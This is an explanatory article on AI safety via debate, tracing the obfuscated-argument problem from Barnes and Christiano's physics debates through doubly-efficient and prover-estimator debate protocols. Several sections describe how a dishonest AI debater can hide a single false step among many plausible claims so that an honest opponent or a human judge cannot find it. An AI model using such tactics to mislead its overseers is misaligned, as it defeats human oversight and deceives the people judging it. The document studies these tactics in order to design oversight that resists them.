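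Finally, debaters had to be able to state probabilities. Suppose the honest estimate for some claim is 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which debaters get the best expected score by stating their real probability. With a logarithmic rule, the liar gains about 0.02 points each of those 98 times and loses about 5.3 points each of the other two. Over 100 such claims, the liar ends up nearly nine points behind.

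Probabilities also have to reflect how claims depend on each other. An honest debater may be sure that one of the claims A and B is false without knowing which. Answering 50% to each would not rule out both being true. Under the rules, debaters therefore give the probability of B *given* A, which is zero here.

### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

Cross-examination also extended the problems debate could settle in theory from those in PSPACE to those in NEXP. NEXP contains PSPACE and is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. The extension matters whenever an argument depends on something too big to write in the transcript.

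Suppose Alice claims that a map with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions, whose borders follow from a short rule, can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours share a colour. The colouring is too large for her to write down. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask about one region after another, but Alice could choose each colour in light of his earlier questions, and he would run out of turns before she was forced to give two neighbours the same colour.

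With cross-examination, Bob puts each question to a separate copy of Alice, saved when she made her claim. No copy knows what Bob has asked the others, so the copies can be consistent only if they all use a single colouring that Alice chose beforehand. If three colours are not enough, that colouring must give two neighbouring regions the same colour. Bob is a copy of the same model and can predict the answers, so he asks about those two regions, and the judge only has to see that the colours match.

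Barnes and colleagues worked through an equivalent case, a very long computation whose memory is too large for the transcript. The copies' answers determine the value of every bit at every step, so the honest debater can again halve the computation until a single false step is left.

Bob's task is much harder than the judge's because he has to find one bad border among a practically endless number of good ones. The proof assumes he can because, like the 2018 theorem, it gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

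### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes found a problem with this assumption while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She was confident that, without friction, the water from both pipes must travel equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and should therefore squirt water further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was false.

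She could have offered the perpetual motion argument and hoped the judge would find it more convincing. But the judge would then have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, something debate is supposed to avoid.

By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could create this situation in every physics problem they had been studying. They called such an argument an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but very few of its many steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

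They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. The honest debater cites such a test and proves that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater does not know which. A debater who could always identify a false claim could keep halving the range and find a factor in about a thousand steps.

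RSA-2048 was still unbroken in early December 2026. On 1 December, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed an 896-bit number as the factoring record. An Anthropic researcher had factored it in September using Claude and idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but that there was no public evidence for it.

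The dishonest debater can copy the honest debater's complaint and say, "There is a mistake somewhere in your proof, though I cannot find it either." A judge who checks a single step will find it correct if it comes from the honest proof, and almost always if it comes from the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that none exists. One reader asked why the judge couldn't just check every line of the honest proof, which seems the right approach for this question. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on a famously hard computation.

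The physics arguments were harder to rule out, because honest arguments about physics also become long and fragile when every step has to make sense to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest argument, and it already had about 30 claims. The biggest disagreement over the lowest-level claims was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

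### From four claims to 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe for the liar's argument. The liar chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were correct and has about an even chance of being true if it is not. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help the argument if the judge accepts it. The liar then defends the subclaim in the same way and repeats the process, eventually building up a large stock of useful assumptions, many of them false.

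Their version in formal logic shows exactly how this hides an error. Suppose the liar wants to prove a false statement F. The liar picks some unrelated statement A, which neither debater can settle and which is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F, meaning "if A, then F"

Claims 1 and 2 together imply F, which is false, so they cannot both be true. An "if–then" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Claim 2 is therefore false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is wrong, and finding out which would require knowing whether A is true.

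The liar now supports each claim with two more, using new uncertain statements B and C:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The two lower claims under each heading do imply the claim above them, so the liar has not made a mistake in reasoning. But one of the four is always false:

| If A is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | 1.1 |
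| false | B is false | 1.2 |
| true | C is true | 2.1 |
| true | C is false | 2.2 |

The four cases are equally likely if the debaters know nothing about A, B and C. Any claim can be split in the same way, with a true claim resting on two true ones and a false claim on one true and one false. If the original claim is false, each new level therefore doubles the number of claims at the bottom but leaves only one of them false. Ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. Checking 100 of them at random finds the false one about 10% of the time.

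In the prime-counting game, Alice's lie was also in one place among many, but Bob caught her quickly because he knew the true count in each half of the range and could follow the error down. Here, an honest debater who knew the truth about one uncertain statement at each level could likewise reach the false claim in ten correct choices. Without that knowledge, each choice is a coin toss, and the chance of reaching the false claim is one in 1,024.

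Random checking works better when the liar needs more false claims. If the false conclusion required a tenth of the 1,024 claims to be wrong, 100 random checks would miss all of them less than once in 10,000 attempts. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, formally requires a related kind of robustness.

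### What efficient debaters can support

Barnes and Christiano expressed this limit in terms of complexity theory. They wrote that if the debaters are polynomial-time programs, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, provides a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers, with a small chance of error. MA is roughly NP with a randomized checker, and theorists believe it is much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP.

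A debater with limited time cannot be relied on to find one flaw in an exponentially large argument, so debate is limited to arguments short enough for the debaters to go through in full. Debate seems to add little for these, because each debater could write out the whole argument and a model trained to imitate a careful human could check every line. A reader proposed a similar scheme in which each side writes its complete case beforehand and the other quotes unsupported passages from it. The reply was that this would work and was close to how one would run debates in practice, but that it reached only the complexity class MA, because the debaters would have to be able to write down the whole argument.

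This limit still allows arguments that are much too long for an unaided person, as long as they are small relative to the computing power used in training. It matters mainly because experts know many things they cannot spell out. Barnes and Christiano thought that in many cases an expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but could not, in reasonable time, write an argument that justifies that confidence in steps a layperson can check. The expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, and may trust them because those concepts have worked on hundreds of earlier problems.

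Another reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step but probably wouldn't work. A physicist might feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will be clean, but that feeling comes from solving many problems and is hard to defend to someone who has solved none. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she would be suspicious of a long argument about forces when a short one about energy was available, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

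A trained model could be in the physicist's position on most subjects. If it relies on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training, it could in principle state how well the rule did on each half of the data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. But neither debater is likely to remember the data in that detail. The slinky question had raised a small version of this problem in 2019, and the team had been able to leave it out. Barnes and Christiano now looked for a separate method for inspecting what a model has learned from data, and they expected debate to handle only step-by-step reasoning.

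The researchers thought the obfuscated-argument problem also affected iterated amplification, Christiano's related proposal, in which a model learns to answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. A bad breakdown can include questions that the model cannot answer, and a supervisor may not notice without expanding the entire tree of sub-questions.

### How good the evidence was, and what was new

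Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what the team had done, and that they had been fiddling around with debates between people. The debaters were team members and a small number of contractors, and the questions came from one subject. The team improved its choice of judges by accepting only people who passed a short test of attention and reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong. But neither account of the work reports how often judges chose correctly under the final rules, so their accuracy can't be compared with the 90% target.

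There is even less evidence about obfuscated arguments. The researchers constructed several and saw no easy way to find the flaws. When a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes said that they had not established the problem in a way that should necessarily convince others, although she was pessimistic herself. People may also be a poor guide to how AI debaters would use the tactic, since the reply to the same reader suggested that models might be able to use it even if people are not naturally good at it.

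Physics is also unusual in that both sides of a debate accept the same basic premises. One reader doubted that the analysis applied to most bad arguments, because believers and atheists, for example, each have a largely self-consistent worldview and reject the other's assumptions more than their logic. Another replied that all arguments rest on unproven assumptions. Neither comment shows that obfuscated arguments are rare, but a debater who can exploit a judge's political or religious premises may not need one.

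The formal construction proves that an error can be hidden in this way, so no experiment is needed to show it. The debates are needed to support the further claim that liars can do this often, on ordinary questions, without giving themselves away. Barnes and Christiano said explicitly that this second claim was their only new contribution. They wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier that the best strategy may require more computing power than the debaters have. Barnes also told Filan that Irving and colleagues had made this point in the 2018 paper.

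The 2019 work had come closer to the obfuscated-argument problem. Besides the debate about the pipes, Barnes and colleagues described a counting game like the one with primes, in which the debaters can count small ranges exactly but only estimate large ones. A liar who slightly exaggerates the total can split the excess evenly between the two halves at every step, so the honest debater has to guess which half to dispute. With eight errors spread over about a million numbers, 20 random guesses would end on an error about once in 131,000 debates. The team listed this as the next problem to solve and expected the dishonest debater to use it to force a draw.

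A year later, Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They had hoped that a capable model, even with limited computing power, would have clever internal ways of representing a huge argument, and that debate would let it unpack just the parts a judge needed to see. They now considered that hope "overly optimistic".

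## Theory for debaters with limited computation

Because of the obfuscated-argument problem, debate had no guarantee that applied to debaters anyone could build. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind supplied one in November 2023 and presented it the next year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They called their version doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater beats a dishonest debater with unlimited computation, while using only slightly more computation than solving the problem directly would take. The judge needs only a few human judgements.

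### Human judgement as an oracle

The judge in the 2018 theorem was a polynomial-time program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead model human judgement as an oracle, a standard device in complexity theory. An oracle is a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. The task is a program, *M*, that may consult the oracle as it runs.

*M* can be a set of instructions in English. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the existing studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. The oracle determines whether a study has a clear flaw.

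The correct answer is defined as the output of *M* when people answer all its questions. Running *M* this way could take thousands of expert judgements, far too many for one training example. The debaters instead predict what a person would say. Only the judge consults real people, so the number of human judgements needed depends only on the judge's questions. After training, the user accepts the first debater's output unless the second debater objects, and no human judgements are needed.

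The black box is also why there are two debaters. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single powerful system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the proof needs the code of the computation, and nobody has the code for human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why one system is not enough in general when there is an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check them all unless an opponent says which one to check.

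Chen and colleagues found that one system is enough if the result can tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers, because the judge can then check a random sample. They wanted to avoid debate because it assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful. The objection about equal capability applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater beats even a much stronger liar. However, the honest debater must still be able to carry out the whole computation, and the theorems do not show that training will produce an honest debater.

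### One check in a million steps

Suppose the caffeine plan takes a million steps, and Alice claims that its output is "yes". The debate has three stages.

1. Alice writes out all million steps, including her prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob carries out the plan himself, compares his record with hers, and names the first step where they differ.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it, asking a person if it is a human judgement. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

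If the true output is "no", Alice must have made a mistake, since a million correct steps would have ended in "no". The first step where the two records differ must be a mistake by Alice, because the records agree on everything before it. For example, Bob might name step 618,204, where Alice predicted that a person would find no clear flaw in a particular study. The judge asks a person about that study and ignores the other 999,999 steps. If every step in Alice's record is correct, any step Bob names will pass.

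Bob finds the lie by doing the task once. In the prime-counting game from 2018, finding it could have taken him 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that uses the halving method from 2018, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The judge then has to read the computation's full state in every round, which is a lot of reading if the state includes notes on hundreds of studies. Naming the step directly avoids this, but the judge must be free to skip most of the transcript. The paper allows this as part of its rules for cross-examination. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read when every step is a simple logical operation on two bits. For a million steps, it is 23 bits: 20 for the location of the disputed step, one for its output and two for its inputs. (Their general results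 return to debaters with unlimited computing power.)

In the main theorems below, *T* is the number of steps in the computation, *S* is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of one question to a person. O(*T*) means at most a fixed multiple of *T*, so O(1) is a number that does not grow with the task.

| Human answers and protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
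| Fixed answers, halving | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Fixed answers, naming the wrong step | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Random answers, *K*-Lipschitz computation | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

The honest debater always wins when the answers are fixed. When they are random, *M* may give different outputs on different runs, so the correct answer is "yes" if *M* outputs "yes" more than two thirds of the time and "no" if it does so less than one third of the time. The judge then says "yes" with probability at least 3/5 when the correct answer is "yes" and at most 2/5 when it is "no". Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap.

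The protocols also work when Alice has to propose a solution first, for example by devising the caffeine plan herself, as long as a *T*-step program with oracle access can check it. The time limits then cover only the checking, on the assumption that an honest Alice already has the solution.

### When people disagree

People give different answers to the same question, so the third theorem treats each human answer as random. At every step, Alice states the probability that the next entry is "yes", and the debaters draw the entry together. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep the fractional part, and the entry is "yes" if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. Neither debater can bias the draw, because the result is uniformly random if either debater picked at random.

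Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to many raters. For example, if Alice claimed a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study, she wins when the share of raters who find one is close enough to 3/4.

The joint draw also stops Alice from choosing the random events in a simulation to suit herself, a problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. The solution works for simulations that a debater can run from start to finish, if the result is not too sensitive to small errors, but not for the exponentially long simulations that the 2018 theorem covers when no chance is involved.

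The restriction on sensitivity is there because Alice could misstate every probability by an amount too small to detect. Suppose a computation outputs "yes" only if a million separate judgements all come out "yes", and each is certain to. If Alice lowers each probability by one in a million, the chance of a final "yes" falls from 100% to 37%. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that for the real oracle *O*, any other oracle *O*′ and every input *x*,

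|P[*M*ᴼ(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*ᴼ′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · sup |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|

where 1 stands for "yes" and the supremum on the right is over all questions *z*. In words, changing the human probabilities by at most some amount changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than *K* times that amount.

In the example with a million necessary judgements, *K* is more than 600,000. For a majority vote among a million judgements that each have a 70% chance of "yes", *K* is only about 5, because those probabilities would have to shift by about 20 percentage points to reverse the result. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so debate saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. For a million steps, that square root is 1,000.

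This doesn't fit well with the paper's opening example, a legal contract in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. A contract is acceptable only if every clause is, so checking one is the sensitive kind of computation. One remedy is to have *M* ask several people about each clause and take the majority view, a kind of redundancy that Chen and colleagues also suggest. This helps if most people agree about each clause, but much less if they are evenly split.

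The number of judgements can be constant and still very large. The judge must collect 192*d*² ln 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. Even with *K* = 1, this is about 20 million answers, many more than the million-step computation would have needed without debate. The theorem therefore shows that the human work stops growing as tasks get longer, but it does not make the amount of work practical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem with different constants in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, mainly to learn the language.

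### What debate gave up and gained

The 2018 theorem covers all of PSPACE, including questions whose full justification is exponentially long. Doubly-efficient debate covers only computations that the honest debater can write out in full, in steps that a person could check given enough time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, calls this "a more limited class of problems".

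In return, the theorem describes a debater that someone could build. The ICML version of the paper points out that a protocol that assumes an honest debater with unlimited computing power can look sound even though an honest language model could win only by searching through every possible solution. The number of human judgements also falls, from a polynomial in *T* to a constant. The central claim of 2018, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is now a theorem for this class of problems, because refuting a lie takes O(*T* log *T*) steps however much computation the dishonest debater used to construct it.

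The new protocols stay within the class MA, the limit that Barnes and Christiano had set for efficient debaters. The theorems cover the version of MA with a human oracle, but when the oracle's answers are random, they cover only problems that are less sensitive to changes in the oracle. Barnes and Christiano had thought that within MA, debate added little to a model that imitates a careful person. Doubly-efficient debate has a reasonable answer, which is that nobody knows whether real people would agree with the imitation unless someone checks it, and an opponent shows the judge where to look.

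However, the debaters must predict human judgements extremely accurately. Suppose that 10,000 of the million steps are human judgements and Alice predicts 99.9% of them correctly. About ten of her entries are then wrong, and Bob can win by naming one, even if her final answer is right. The protocol for random answers allows some error, but with *K* = 1 the judge rejects any probability off by more than about 0.17 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that they may be attributing too much power to AI systems, and asked whether roughly correct predictions could be enough.

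### When the procedure gives the wrong answer

These theorems guarantee that debate reproduces the output of *M*, not that the output is true. If the caffeine plan lets in badly run trials, an honest debater has to defend the resulting bad analysis. Treating human answers as random helps with careless mistakes but not with shared ones. If 90% of raters hold the same misconception about a statistical method, Alice wins by predicting 90%, and Bob gains nothing by explaining why the raters are wrong.

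Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed errors of this kind as an open problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, took up the problem in May 2025. Its *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* replaces the assumption that *M* always gives a safe answer with the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose any fraction ε of the questions and overwrite the human answers to them. If the debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only if her argument holds whichever answers he overwrites.

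The difficulty is that ε, the fraction of questions people get wrong, depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate into that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time. UK AISI therefore distinguishes the natural distribution of questions from the one that debates produce. Researchers can observe which questions debates produce by watching trained debaters, but they would still have to assume that people are mostly right about those questions.

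One commenter asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the relevant questions have no known answer. The commenter also worried that Bob could use his allowance to overwrite every answer relevant to the debate, since the questions involved are a tiny share of all possible questions. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers to compare with. Failing that, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This would show how much protection they can get while keeping debate useful, which may be less than they need. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also from 2025, lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

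### Why recursion brings obfuscation back

In the million-step example, Alice cannot hide a mistake from Bob because he can redo every step. This no longer holds when the version people can check is too long for either debater to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post from the same research team, examines this case.

The post first considers whether some AI reasoning might be impossible to break into steps that people can judge. Such steps should exist, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and on a widely held view, any computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But there could be too many steps to check, since *n*¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial and turns ten steps into 10¹⁰⁰. A model might also answer quickly using a rule of thumb learned from its entire training data, while the justification that people could check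 is as long as the data.

To model this, the post adds a second oracle for what the debaters know. It can answer some questions that the human oracle cannot, and it can reply "I don't know". Suppose Alice can solve a problem in 1,000 steps of her own, and each of those expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check, so the full human version has a million steps. The obvious shortcut is to debate in two rounds. Alice writes her own 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, Alice expands it into 1,000 human steps, Bob picks one of those, and the judge checks it. Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million, and with four levels she would write 4,000 instead of a trillion.

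The shortcut fails if Alice fills in answers that neither debater knows, for example by claiming that none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor of RSA-2048. To be sure of catching her, Bob has to expand all 1,000 claims, which again takes a million steps. Doubly-efficient debate avoids such obfuscated arguments only by requiring the honest debater to work through the whole human version. Li and colleagues make the same point about an argument with *d* levels, where each claim splits into *q* subclaims. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters' work would still grow as *q*ᵈ, which is ten billion when *q* and *d* are both ten.

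The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. He picks two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If she again claims to know that the ranges contain no factors, he exposes her by revealing the primes. For this to work, Bob must be able to make up questions whose answers he secretly knows, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the real ones.

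That is not always possible. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that working backwards from the output is infeasible. If a puzzle gives a number *x* and asks for a second number *w* such that hashing the two together produces one fixed output, Bob cannot plant an answer, because finding even one such pair is hard. If the puzzle may ask for any output, Bob can choose *x* and *w* first and then ask for whatever output they produce. The post reports an unsuccessful search for a general rule separating the two cases. One candidate was to require that every question come up about as often as its negation, which would let Bob plant answers easily. But the negation of an easy question can be very hard. It is easy to check whether a network contains a short route between two points, but generally intractable to check whether it contains a long route that never visits the same point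 twice.

A commenter raised a simpler objection, that the fresh copy of Alice could just say "I don't know". The team conceded that this would count against her only if Bob's question were known to be about as hard as the real one, and that they did not know how to make this precise. Another commenter hoped that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances that people could learn to recognise. The team was more optimistic about tasks like finding the best option, where a debater with more time finds better answers. For these tasks, researchers could give each side extra computation in turn and see whether the result changes. Factoring does not allow such gradual progress, because a debater has nothing to show until they find a factor.

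The team's next protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), drops the planted questions and keeps the human oracle, but it limits debate to arguments whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities of their subclaims are slightly wrong.

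## Protocols designed to defeat obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making the honest debater work through everything a person would need to check. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) brings back the shortcut of splitting a claim into parts and following only one of them. In earlier recursive debates, the second debater, Bob, had to pick out the false subclaim, which an obfuscated argument makes infeasible. The main change is that he now only has to give reasonable odds for the subclaims, and Alice has to find a mistake in those odds.

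### Betting on the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. A debate runs as follows, with "true" and "yes" counted as 1 and "false" and "no" as 0.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with Bob's probability produces a provisional answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
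2. Alice calls Bob's latest estimate too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a rule fixed in advance turns the marks into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains the difference between this verdict and Bob's earlier estimate if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
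5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the last level a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins or loses the difference between that judgement and Bob's estimate.

Step 4 penalizes Bob for contradicting himself between rounds. The stakes also rise by a factor of ρ (rho) each round, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If Bob bluffs early, an honest Alice may lose points, but she wins back more when he contradicts himself or when the person decides.

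Suppose Alice claims that a huge number *N* is prime. *N* is the product of two large primes, like RSA-2048. Both debaters can tell that it is not prime, but neither can factor it. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one subclaim is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. Under the old rules, Bob has to choose a range to dispute, and he chooses wrongly nine times out of ten.

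Under the new rules he gives the original claim a probability of 0. He then states that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so every subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Any draw from these odds contains one false subclaim, which agrees with his original 0, and Alice wins nothing in step 4. She now has to pick a range and bet against the 90%. If, for simplicity, a person could check a single range, her rewards would be:

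| The range she picks | Chance | Reward for "too low" | Reward for "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| has no factor (subclaim true) | 9 in 10 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| has a factor (subclaim false) | 1 in 10 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

She breaks even either way, because she knows no more than Bob about where the factor is. If she split her chosen range into ten again, Bob would give each smaller range a 99% chance of containing no factor, and she would still break even.

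Bob has to assign probabilities to the ten subclaims jointly. If he gave each one an independent 90% chance of being true, all ten would come out true in about 35% of draws (0.9¹⁰), and Alice could profit by saying that his original estimate of 0 was too low.

Alice would also profit if she knew where the factor was, perhaps because she had multiplied the two primes herself. She would pick the range containing it, call the 90% estimate too high and gain 0.9. The proof deals with this by letting Bob try out draft estimates on copies of Alice and lower any that the copies keep calling too high.

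### Odds that Alice cannot fault

Bob's odds are not the truth, which is that one particular range contains a factor. They only have to pass every test that Alice could run. Computer scientists call two sources of data computationally indistinguishable if no program of a given size can tell them apart by more than a small margin δ. Here one source is the true answers to the subclaims, and the other is answers drawn from Bob's probabilities *p*. For every permitted test *f*, the requirement is

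|E[*f*(question, true answers, *p*)] − E[*f*(question, answers drawn from *p*, *p*)]| < δ

where E is the average over the questions in training. Alice's reward is itself one of these tests, because a strategy that reliably beat Bob's odds would also tell them apart from the truth. If the odds pass every test, she gains less than 2δ per round on average after the first small reward.

The proof constructs such odds by repeated correction. It starts with equal probabilities for all combinations, and whenever a test built from Alice's behaviour exposes a difference from the truth, it shifts the odds to remove that difference. A standard result about this kind of learning limits the number of corrections to a multiple of 2^*q*/δ². For ten subclaims and δ = 0.01, the limit is roughly 90 million. Nobody could follow this procedure in practice, since every correction requires knowing the true answers.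 The proof shows that some program of limited size produces good odds, but training would have to find it another way.

### The guarantee and its price

The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim she uses, and that her argument is stable, a condition explained below. For a debate with *d* levels it then gives two limits on her reward:

- An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however much computation Bob uses.
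- For any strategy Alice might adopt, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to *P*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly. His program has size O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²) for questions of length *n*, and may consult Alice at every step.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. An Alice who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.0031 plus η. The honest Alice therefore earns more if η is smaller than the difference of about 0.0008.

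In 2018 Irving and colleagues hoped for honesty in every ordinary equilibrium. The new theorem instead uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other player plays the best reply. Alice leads because the proof can construct Bob's odds only once her strategy is fixed. In every such equilibrium, allowing for small departures from perfect play, she answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly. For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against a well-prepared opponent.

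The equilibrium result gives 95% accuracy in the example with ρ = 4 and three levels only if Alice has a stable argument on all but about 4 questions in 100,000. The same limit applies to questions where she cannot answer her own subclaims.

Bob's workload is also large, mainly because he must give a probability for every combination of subclaims. With ten subclaims (*q* = 10), 2^(3*q*) is about a billion. A three-level argument with ten-way splits has only 1,000 claims at the bottom, so checking them all would take less work. The protocol saves work only on much deeper arguments, where the number of levels grows while *q* stays fixed. Even there, η has to shrink as the stakes do, so Bob's work grows roughly as ρ²ᵈ, compared with *q*ᵈ for checking everything. The protocol therefore saves work only if ρ is below about the square root of *q*.

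Unlike doubly-efficient debate, the protocol does not require the honest debater to write out the whole human-checkable argument. It does require stability, and Alice must be able to answer her own subclaims, which is hard to check when nobody else knows the answers. The paper suggests checking Alice's average reward after training, which falls below a known threshold if she cannot meet the conditions. But this threshold holds only if Bob is well trained, because a dishonest Alice could earn just as much against a weak Bob.

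### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answers to its subclaims are drawn at random and each is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold whether the errors are independent or correlated.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If each estimate is off by at most 5 percentage points, the conclusion is off by at most 20.

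| Argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies favour the drug, and the majority decides | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies favour the drug, and the majority decides | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| Ten steps, all of which must be right | 1 of the 10 | 10 |

The example of the ten ranges shows how even a true argument can fail if it is unstable. Suppose *N* is prime and Alice knows that all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can insist that exactly one is false. Each of his estimates is off by only 10 percentage points, but together they imply that *N* is certainly not prime. When a person checks the last claim, Alice gains only 0.1 for exposing his estimate. If Bob does the same at every level, she gains 0.01 in a two-level debate and 0.001 in a three-level one. In general, an estimator who does not already know the answer cannot tell a true argument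 of this kind from a false one, so the protocol rejects both. This prevents a dishonest Alice from benefiting from instability, but it also means that users lose some correct answers.

The first definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. It limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. Three researchers who then joined the project found the mistake. The corrected version, dated July 2026, limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability instead.

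It is unclear how many useful arguments are stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* expects small values of ρ in empirical science and law, where conclusions rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Chen and colleagues defend their similar condition, robustness, by arguing that because people make mistakes, a conclusion that a few mistaken human answers could reverse means little. That is a decent reason to distrust unstable arguments, but it does not show that the arguments people need are stable.

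The physics debates at OpenAI suggest that some of them are not. In the honest argument that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the debaters never differed by more than about four percentage points on a basic claim. If errors of that size can reverse a conclusion, ρ is at least 25.

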